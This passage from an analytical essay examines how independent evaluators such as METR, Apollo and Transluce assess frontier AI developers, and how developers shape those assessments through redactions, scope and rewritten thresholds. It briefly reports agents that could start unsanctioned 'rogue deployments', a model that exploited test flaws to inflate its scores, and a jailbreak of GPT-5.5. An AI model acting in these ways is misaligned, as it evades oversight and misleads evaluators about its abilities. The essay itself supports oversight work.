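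The companies had no right to approve the public report. They got a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, and METR made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

By METR's own account, companies kept other kinds of influence. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

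Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, provided you would do the same with a flattering one. Letting companies leave without telling the public is harder to justify. Suppose ten companies join a pilot like this and private reports find serious problems at three. If two of those three leave, the public report will show serious problems at one company in eight (about 13%), when the true share was three in ten (30%). The published Frontier Risk Report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

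METR still reached a conclusion unflattering to the developers. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could make such a deployment very hard to stop. But because METR avoided comparing the companies, readers couldn't easily tell which had the most to fix.

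### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto what they published. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and kept the power to require some redactions of sensitive findings.

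In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this much material, an outside evaluator has to know what to ask for, while someone inside the company can come across evidence that nobody thought to offer.

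Outside evaluators still face limits when they work on site, though. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

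The same paper recommends that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. If they ask for more, the developer should either agree or give them a specific reason for refusing. It also recommends that the assessment run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. An evaluator who is there all year can check whether the developer has fixed a problem, and the developer has less chance to make things look better before a visit.

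### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. On November 16, the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

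Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They can use a few models, read raw chains of thought and many old transcripts, and run some tests of their own. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce.

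OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the unredacted report.

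Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, compared with less than one for the METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert the people who train and control them. But the extra time may not help much if OpenAI lets Apollo see only a small part of the company's work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", which Apollo considers too narrow for a credible embedded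 assessment. Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI chose the run and agreed to METR's access, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

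Goodfire's role is different. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but a developer that wanted to buy its evaluator does not have an arm's-length relationship with it.

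Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he says they fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems clearly right, since Transluce says the same about its own access.

### Who decides

| Step | Interface test of Mythos 5 | Frontier Risk Report | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | UK's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | METR | METR | METR, within a role Anthropic set out | Assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Institute |
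| Setting the threshold | Anthropic | Each company | Anthropic | OpenAI | Developer |
| Elicitation | METR | METR | METR | Assessors, on selected models | Institute |
| Running | METR | METR | METR, on Anthropic's equipment | Assessors, on OpenAI's premises | Institute |
| Scoring | METR | METR | METR | Assessors | Institute |
| Interpreting | Both, separately | Both, separately | Both, separately | Both, separately | Both, separately |
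| Publishing | METR published a summary | METR, after companies' redactions | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic | Assessors, with redactions and possible delays | Both |
| Granting access | Anthropic | Each company | Anthropic | OpenAI, request by request | Developer |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic | Each company, at first silently | Anthropic | OpenAI, by not renewing | Developer |

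"Both, separately" means the evaluator publishes its own view of the evidence, but the developer still decides what the evidence means for a release. If an evaluator concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer could disagree and carry on.

Outside evaluators now have a lot of control over elicitation, running and scoring, the stages where New York's teachers and the Chicago cheats distorted test results. Developers still control what happens before and after those stages. They decide which models and records an evaluator sees, which threshold counts, and whether there will be another evaluation. An Italian school couldn't tell INVALSI's examiner which class to watch or send the examiner home, but a developer can do something close to both.

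Apollo similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a modest remedy for the last problem. A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

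### Most of the best evidence, removed

METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of how a right to redact works in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

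METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact material, and to say whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This gave readers a clearer warning than the Frontier Risk Report six months earlier, in which METR mentioned redactions only when they seemed highly relevant.

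Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since the study was about how AI speeds up AI research and a rival would want to know exactly how Anthropic does it. But this means the information Anthropic wanted to keep secret was largely the same as the evidence. The redactions may also have unintentionally biased the published evidence. If the details most useful to a competitor are about what worked, removing them will tend to make the speed-up look smaller. METR could still publish its overall estimate, which took account of everything it had seen.

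So readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in September in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that such trust should be kept to a minimum. Outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and judge the difficult questions themselves. Otherwise they can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can get away with hiring the friendly one. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, although it left out the prompts and code. The November study falls well short, and METR could do little about that.

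### Friends, tokens and a small team

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks many at METR would fail that standard.

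Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. The free tokens that METR accepts from developers are also worth a lot of money. Ten million dollars of METR's recent funding came from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. Anthropic can also remove METR whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to a government examiner.

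METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and says it will disclose in its reports any conflict it couldn't mitigate. It can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its funders include charitable foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

These answers address some objections better than others. The donation rule covers employees, but Gyges is worried about funders who are investors. The tokens aren't a salary, but they give developers some leverage over METR's research. Adan and colleagues classify who controls the resources behind an evaluation. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

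The size of the team matters less than Gyges suggests, as long as METR chooses where to look. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 safety records contain a serious problem. If evaluators read 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the company picks the 300, the calculation no longer applies, and hiring more evaluators wouldn't help. METR is still short of staff, though. Its website lists about 25 technical employees, so the team at Anthropic takes up roughly a quarter of them, and METR also has work at OpenAI.

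Social ties are a more serious problem, because rules about money don't cover them, just as such rules wouldn't have stopped New York's teachers. Embedding could make these ties harder to avoid. Italy's examiners were strangers who stayed for a test, while METR's team may share an office with Anthropic's staff for months. The best evidence that METR isn't just trying to please friends at Anthropic is what it has published. In May, METR (2026) called Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and in November METR thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

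Readers can't tell from published criticism how much an evaluator held back, though, and METR has said that it held some back. It also said that its need for good relations shaped the Frontier Risk Report, including the option of a silent exit. This supports Gyges's last objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A developer with that power doesn't have to threaten the evaluator, who will already have thought about the possibility. Anthropic has publicly committed to embedded evaluators, so removing METR would be embarrassing, but declining to expand its access might attract little notice.

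Apollo and Transluce have been at least as blunt about OpenAI. Apollo publicly complained about its access months before the pilot was due to end. Both had negotiated the right to describe the conditions they worked under. That right seems valuable because it lets an evaluator warn the public about a weak assessment without revealing secrets.

### Which restrictions protect secrets?

A restriction that only protects secrets should apply equally to favorable and unfavorable findings. Background checks and rules requiring evaluators to use company laptops on company premises meet this standard. Working on-site gives evaluators more to examine than remote access does, and it can be safer because less sensitive material leaves the building.

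A developer's right to redact an evaluator's findings is acceptable only if it is narrow. Apollo says that OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce's terms allow redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader because almost anything an embedded evaluator discovers is non-public until the evaluator publishes it. Transluce has some protection, because it can say when a redaction affected its conclusions and the Safety and Security Committee will see the full text. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government body if the company fails to deal with them.

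Other restrictions protect a real secret but also let the developer influence the verdict:

| Restriction | What it protects | How it could shape the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before publication | A security flaw that OpenAI hasn't fixed yet | The finding may arrive after the decision it bears on |
| No results on internal-only models | Plans for unreleased products | The public hears nothing about risks inside the company |
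| OpenAI approves the staff | Security and confidentiality | OpenAI could keep out a harsh critic |
| OpenAI must confirm what employees say | Accuracy, and staff who speak loosely | OpenAI could confirm the reassuring remarks and not the others |

The last restriction applies to Apollo, which can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is defensible, because an engineer's informal guess isn't the company's position. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But an employee who tells Apollo about a problem can't be sure that the public will learn of it.

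The ban on results about internal models may do more harm than it appears to, because developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The Hugging Face incident began with internal testing. A ban that ended when OpenAI released the model, or after a fixed period, would protect most of the same commercial plans.

Control over scope is the most powerful of these tools because it can work without any redactions. If the evaluators never see the training run in which a model misbehaved, their report will omit it even if OpenAI lets them publish every word. Some limits on scope are reasonable, since six people can't examine everything and some projects have little to do with safety. Transluce's promise to list refused requests helps, but evaluators can only request records they know exist.

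Keeping a company's exit private protects no technical secrets, because the company could withdraw its confidential information and still let METR report that it had taken part and left.

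## When is the developer the better scorer?

An outside scorer has less reason to favour the model, but usually knows less about it too. Developers argue, with some justification, that they know their models better, much as a teacher who has read a pupil's work for a year knows more than an examiner who has never met the pupil and sees only a few hours of it.

### A year's work against one exam

Suppose luck with the questions, or a bad night's sleep, typically throws any one piece of a pupil's work off by 10 marks. An outsider who marks a single exam will be about 10 marks out. A teacher who averages ten pieces will be only 10/√10, or 3.2, marks out, because the good and bad luck partly cancel. Now suppose the teacher is also generous and adds 5 marks to everything. The teacher's typical error becomes

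√(3.2² + 5²) ≈ 5.9

which is still much smaller than the examiner's. The teacher would have to add about 9.5 marks before the honest stranger did better.

This assumes that the luck in each piece is independent. If the teacher has misjudged the pupil, the same mistake could affect all ten. There is little direct evidence, but *A focus on teacher assessment reliability in GCSE and GCE*, a review of research on England's exams, mentions Australian work suggesting that teachers may classify pupils slightly more accurately than tests do. In Italy, pupils' test results matched their school grades more closely when an outside examiner was in the room, so those grades probably reflected real differences in ability.

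If a school adds 5 marks to everyone's grade, its grades still show which of two classmates is stronger, but they mislead a university that uses them to predict whether its pupils will do better than those from a stricter school. The Australian state of Queensland, which replaced its public exams with teachers' assessments after a 1970 report, let schools compare their own pupils but used a common test to compare pupils across schools. *An Investigation of the Comparability of Teachers' Assessments of Student Folios* (Masters and McBryde, 1994) describes how each school placed its pupils on a scale from 200 to 400 in each subject. The state then used the test to rescale those marks before ranking applicants for university.

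Teachers also have more reason to be generous once their grades decide something important, as England found in 2020 and 2021.

### The developers' case

Developers' best argument is that they know how to get the most out of their own models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how much results depend on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. In tests of hacking skills on simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when its harness used a method called compaction to preserve the important details of a long task. An honest evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

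Developers can also test a model throughout its training, long before most outsiders see it. They can do this without sending another organisation a dangerous set of questions or a version of the model that answers them.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them. It says that few outside organisations can do them rigorously and securely, and that their methods vary in quality. Repeating a developer's tests properly requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and some of these may reveal trade secrets. The Forum thinks assessors should get only the information they need.

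OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, its downloadable models, is a good example of work the developer is better placed to do. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so OpenAI's staff retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it because few organisations other than major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do it.

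That seems a fair description of 2025, but developers can share much of their advantage. OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. Developers could also lend evaluators computing power.

Outsiders can miss a capability if they stop a test too early. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's token limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported a much weaker model. But the problem was too few tokens rather than too little access, and an outside evaluator discovered it. METR's hardest tasks weren't hard enough for Mythos 5, which is closer to a shortage of time and information. Neither example shows a developer getting the right answer where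 outsiders got it wrong.

Outsiders are sometimes very good at elicitation. The same institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, after its testers used Codex to build a harness for the attack. Outsiders can also overestimate a model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

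A developer may also have the skill to elicit a dangerous capability but little motivation to do so. An outsider who lacks skill and a developer who lacks motivation will both tend to make the model look safer than it is. So when two groups get different results on a capability test, the higher result usually deserves more weight, provided someone has checked that the successes were real.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to let very few people see a test, but those people don't have to work for the developer. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues credit companies with expertise and low cost, but point out that some tests need classified information, which governments are better placed to handle. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside help in classified areas, where developers may lack the data.

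Thurnherr and colleagues add that the risk from a company's conflict of interest depends partly on whether outsiders can verify its results. Schools have long had a way to do this kind of verification.

### How moderation works

England uses moderation for coursework and other assessments that don't fit into a timed exam. Teachers mark all the work, and the school submits the marks to the exam board, which picks a sample from across the range. An outside moderator marks the sample and compares the results with the school's. The current rules are in *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, published by the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards. They took effect in September 2026.

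If the gaps are larger than a set tolerance, but the moderator broadly agrees with the school about which pupils did better, the board can adjust the marks. Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012) explains that the boards calculated this adjustment with a regression, which fits a line through the two sets of marks. Suppose a task is out of 80 and the line comes out as

adjusted mark = 0.9 × school's mark − 1

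Pupils the school marked at 30, 50 and 70 would get 26, 44 and 62. A pupil marked at 60 would get 53, even if the moderator never saw that pupil's work.

It is sensible for the teacher to decide the pupils' order, because the teacher knows them, and for the moderator to decide the level, because the moderator knows the national standard. If the moderator disagrees about the order, the board can ask the school to reconsider it or replace the school's marks with the moderator's for every pupil.

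Moderation still leaves some pupils with the wrong grade. The review of teacher assessment found only one study of this, from 1992, which compared pupils' adjusted marks with the moderator's own. Using the moderator's marks instead would have changed 10% of final grades in psychology and 40% in history.

### GCSE English in 2012

GCSEs are the qualifications that pupils in England take at about 16. In 2012, a school's standing depended heavily on how many pupils got at least a C in English, and teachers marked 60% of the work for the new English courses. Many pupils had already sat their written exam, so their teachers could work out how many more marks each needed for a C, assuming the grade boundaries published in January still applied in June.

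Ofqual found that marks bunched around the totals pupils needed. The same pattern appeared that year in a new reading check that teachers gave to six-year-olds, though the stakes were much lower. The check had a known pass mark of 32, and fewer than 10,000 children scored 31 while more than 40,000 scored 32.

Moderation did not correct most of the generous marking in English. AQA, the largest exam board, judged 95.2% of schools to be within tolerance for English Language and 92.4% for English. But it found clear evidence of over-marking when it analysed a random sample of its records for those schools.

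The tolerance was 6% of the available marks, or up to 6 marks in some units. The boards allowed it because two honest people can disagree about an essay. But honest disagreements should mostly cancel out, and these didn't. Suppose a moderator and a fair teacher typically differ by 3 marks on a piece. If the moderator re-marks five pieces, their average difference should be around 3/√5, or 1.3 marks. If the teacher's marks are 4 higher on average, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the school still passes if no gap is larger than 6. The boards had the evidence to notice this, though AQA kept its records for schools within tolerance only on paper.

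Moderators also checked one unit at a time. The bunching became clear only when Ofqual added together each pupil's coursework and exam marks, which nobody could do until afterwards. A reviewer who checks a developer's safety tests one by one could miss a similar pattern.

Senior examiners noticed the generous marking and raised the grade boundaries in June. That kept the national results almost unchanged, but the higher boundaries applied to strict and generous schools alike. If half of all schools add 4 marks and the board raises the boundary by 2, a pupil at a strict school who would have just passed now fails, while a pupil at a generous school can pass with work that is 2 marks too weak. A regulator that responded to lenient developers by tightening every threshold would also penalise the honest ones.

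Many teachers were furious. The consultancy Capgemini interviewed staff at 100 schools and colleges for Ofqual, and most took the boards' acceptance of their marks as proof that they had marked accurately. CfEY's *Cries from the classroom* (2012) published a reply from a teacher whose department had spent hours checking its marking against the board's examples, and whose marks AQA hadn't adjusted. Their anger is understandable, because a school that was 4 marks too generous got the same letter as one that was exactly right.

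Ofqual refused to restore the January boundaries. It estimated that doing so would have given a C to 85% of the pupils who had sat the most popular written paper in January, compared with 64% who got one in the new courses and 65% the year before. It offered early resits and tightened moderation, but didn't think tighter moderation alone could have prevented the problem.

### Queensland's better record

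Queensland relied on moderation for far more, because for decades it had no external exams in its senior subjects. Panels of teachers from the surrounding district reviewed samples of each school's work, starting with work from the end of the second-last year so that a school could correct its standards before it awarded final results.

To test the system, Masters and McBryde collected 546 pupils' folders of work from 62 schools and had six assessors judge each one independently. The assessors' scores had a correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.92 with the schools' scores (1 would be perfect). The assessors could see the teachers' marks and comments, so these figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. A correlation also can't detect general leniency, since it would stay the same if every teacher added five points.

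Later checks tested directly for leniency. The Queensland Curriculum and Assessment Authority's *Random sampling project* (2015) reported on 1,381 folders that the Authority had chosen and sent to panels in other districts. The panels agreed with the school's grade for 93.8% of the folders, thought 5.7% were a grade too high, and thought 0.5% were a grade too low. Teachers still leaned in their pupils' favour, since the panels found grades too high about eleven times as often as too low, but they were rarely far off. The check took place after pupils had left school, and it couldn't change their results.

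A 2014 review of Queensland's assessment system found no particular "problem to be solved", as quoted in the TJ Ryan Foundation's *Senior Assessment* (2022). Masters co-wrote both that review and the 1994 study. According to NCCA's *Upper Secondary Education in Queensland*, the review concluded that the system was fair and reliable but should be more rigorous, simpler and easier to sustain. In 2019, Queensland began introducing a new system that adds an external assessment and gives the authority more control.

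Under the new procedure described in the QCAA's *Confirmation*, a school marks everyone's work and submits the marks before the authority chooses the sample. The authority takes at least 5 pieces from a group of 6 to 30 pupils, and at least 12 from a group of 200 or more. If reviewers find a consistent pattern in their disagreements with the school, the authority can use it to adjust every pupil's marks. If they disagree but can't find a pattern, the authority asks for more work, if necessary from the whole group. Schools can appeal on behalf of a pupil who doesn't fit the pattern, but the authority has the final say.

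This takes about 3,000 teachers, who review some 150,000 pieces of work a year, according to the QCAA. The QCAA also says the results show accurate and consistent marking, though it is judging its own system.

### Could someone moderate a safety score?

A developer releases too few models for anyone to moderate its final verdicts this way, but a single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. Suppose a developer runs a model through 2,000 situations and counts 40 of them, or 2%, as misbehaviour. An outsider agrees about those 40, then draws 196 at random from the other 1,960 and finds misbehaviour in 6. That suggests about 60 missed cases in all, so the corrected rate is

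(40 + 60) / 2,000 = 5%

With only 6 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, but even 3% is worse than the developer reported.

For this to work, the developer would have to keep every transcript and score. English schools must keep all the coursework they mark until the deadline for challenging results has passed, whether or not a moderator sampled it. In the 2012 English courses, one AQA unit tested speaking and listening, which left no record for a moderator to re-mark, and a senior examiner complained of "very high marks" from teachers.

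The outsider would also have to choose the sample, after the developer had committed itself to a score for every transcript. And the published result would have to change if the sample showed a bias. Reviews of developers' written reports don't meet these conditions:

| | Coursework in England | Queensland since 2019 | Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
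|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the outsider see? | Any pupil's work | Any pupil's work | Transcripts and methods that OpenAI shared | The report, some private evidence and answers to questions |
| Who picks the sample? | Exam board | State authority | OpenAI supplied the material | Anthropic, with some requests by METR |
| Does the outsider re-score it? | Yes | Yes | No, reviewers made recommendations | Mostly not |
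| Who can change the result? | Exam board | State authority | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a developer meant a test or safeguard to work, which may not be how it worked in practice. A reviewer who looks only at a test's design also won't catch mistakes in running it. OpenAI recorded which of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This is good practice, but OpenAI still decided which recommendations to accept, which a school under moderation can't do with a moderator's corrections.

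An advantage of report reviews over moderation is that reviewers can challenge the task, which moderators take as given. METR could object that Anthropic had asked its staff the wrong questions, and the gpt-oss reviewers got OpenAI to change its experiments before it finished them. This resembles another part of Queensland's system, in which the authority approves each school's assessments before pupils take them. A developer could have both kinds of check. Embedded evaluators may be well placed to moderate because they are already near the records, but their current agreements don't let them change a developer's score.

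Even good moderation would leave elicitation with the developer. In 2012, one exam board found that some schools had let pupils redo the same task after reading the teacher's comments. A moderator who saw only the finished essay could have marked it perfectly and still got the wrong idea of what the pupil could do alone. Likewise, a transcript of a model's failed attempt may not show that it would have succeeded with ten times the budget. To find out, the outsider would have to rerun some of the tasks with a stronger set-up, and would probably need the developer's model, harness and advice to do it well.

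## Which scoring procedures make a result hard to bend, whoever runs them?

Developers will probably keep running many of their own safety tests, but some procedures make it harder for any scorer, inside or outside the company, to bend a result. Evaluators can fix the threshold in advance, keep the questions secret, hide the model's identity from the scorer, and have someone else re-score a random sample.

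### States that chose their own pass marks

A threshold doesn't constrain a developer that can move it after seeing how a model is doing. American states had this power under the No Child Left Behind law. They had to show the federal government that their pupils were reaching proficiency, but each state wrote its own tests and decided what score counted as proficient.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, compares these cutoffs by placing them on the scale of NAEP, the national test with no consequences for schools. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives an example. If 70% of a state's pupils meet its standard, and the top 70% of its pupils on NAEP score at least 241, the state's cutoff is equivalent to about 241 on NAEP. NAEP's cut scores haven't changed since the early 1990s.

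Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, found that the proficiency cutoffs of the five strictest and five most lenient states were about 30 NAEP points apart in 2007, nearly a standard deviation of pupils' scores. The difficulty of the cutoff explained about 70% of the variation in states' pass rates, so a high pass rate mostly reflected a lenient cutoff.

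Many states also changed their tests in these years, which gave them an opportunity to move the cutoff. This table covers only those states, and counts each grade and subject separately:

| Period | Cutoff fell | No clear change | Cutoff rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 40 | 14 | 25 |

The first row comes from Bandeira de Mello and colleagues, and the others from NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*. The rows don't add up because each compares a different set of states. States lowered their standards more often than they raised them over the four years, but most of the changes in the last two years were increases.

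NCES warns that this method will produce an answer for any pair of tests, even unrelated ones, so the agency also checks how well the mapping reproduces each school's pass rate. Coaching can also distort the result. If narrow practice raises a state's pass rate from 70% to 80% while its NAEP results stay the same, the cutoff will appear to fall even though no official changed it.

Being able to set one's own threshold doesn't always lead to a lower one. In 2007, 31 states had a fourth-grade reading cutoff below NAEP's "Basic" level. By 2024 only three did, according to preliminary figures from NCES.

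Lowering a test's standards makes improvements in its results hard to trust. Oklahoma reported better results in 2024 without mentioning that it had lowered its standards. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* describes state records showing that, on the old standards, scores would have been flat or slightly down. Illinois lowered its cutoffs more openly in 2025. But Chalkbeat's *Illinois proposes lowering scores students need to be deemed proficient* (2025) reported that the state wouldn't publish results on the old cutoffs, so local officials couldn't compare that year's pupils with those of 2019.

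### Developers that rewrite their own thresholds

Anthropic keeps its thresholds in a voluntary safety policy, and it published five versions of that policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes came just before it had to apply the passage in question:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | A security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Models at that level didn't warrant it | Anthropic activated the standard that month |
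| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, and measures too hard for one company | It had just said that ruling out a research threshold was getting harder |
| May 26, 2026 | A new definition of help with novel weapons | It tracks the threat better | Anthropic judged Mythos 5 in June |
| July 8, 2026 | A stricter test for accelerated research | The old wording could count steady progress as a crossing | The August risk report covered models as of July 15 |

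The February rewrite was the largest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) said it changed the policy partly because the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, especially in biology, where models passed the quick tests but longer studies remained inconclusive. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some protections might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It considered defining the higher safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors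 are blazing ahead".

The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify as stricter or more lenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of April 2026 covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that could replace scarce world-class experts, which is a higher bar, in making weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19, which is a lower one. A model that saves experts a lot of time without replacing them might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Readers can't tell whether the change affected the verdict on Mythos 5, because Anthropic reported its judgement only under the new wording.

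The July change made the research threshold harder to cross. Suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 15 points a year at their fastest, would now improve by only 10 without AI's help, and actually improve by 22. The April wording compared actual progress with the 10, which gives a ratio of 2.2, above the threshold of 2. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a comparison with the 15, which gives only about 1.5. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere, there is less reason to expect progress to speed up further.

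That is a sensible argument, and the timing of all these changes may be innocent, since people discover what is wrong with a definition when they try to use it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a supporter of the February rewrite, argues that others should judge each revision on its merits, because companies that fear criticism for any change will keep bad rules or write timid ones. Fixing a threshold forever would also preserve its mistakes, and it would not necessarily stop scorers from aiming at it, as teachers did with New York's fixed pass mark of 65.

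But Anthropic can change the policy without agreement from anyone outside the company. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list what changed, which is more disclosure than Oklahoma gave. It doesn't promise advance notice, so a new definition can apply to a verdict reached the next day.

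In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its equivalent policy, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "critical" thresholds.

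But on September 1, before it had finished changing the definition, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the existing critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold. A company determined to avoid this finding could have finished changing the definition first.

Two rules could let developers correct their thresholds while leaving them little opportunity to abuse that freedom. A new definition would apply only to models the developer hadn't started testing, and for the next release or two the developer would report its verdict under both the old and new definitions. Readers could then tell whether a different verdict came from a change in the model or in the threshold.

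### Who holds the questions?

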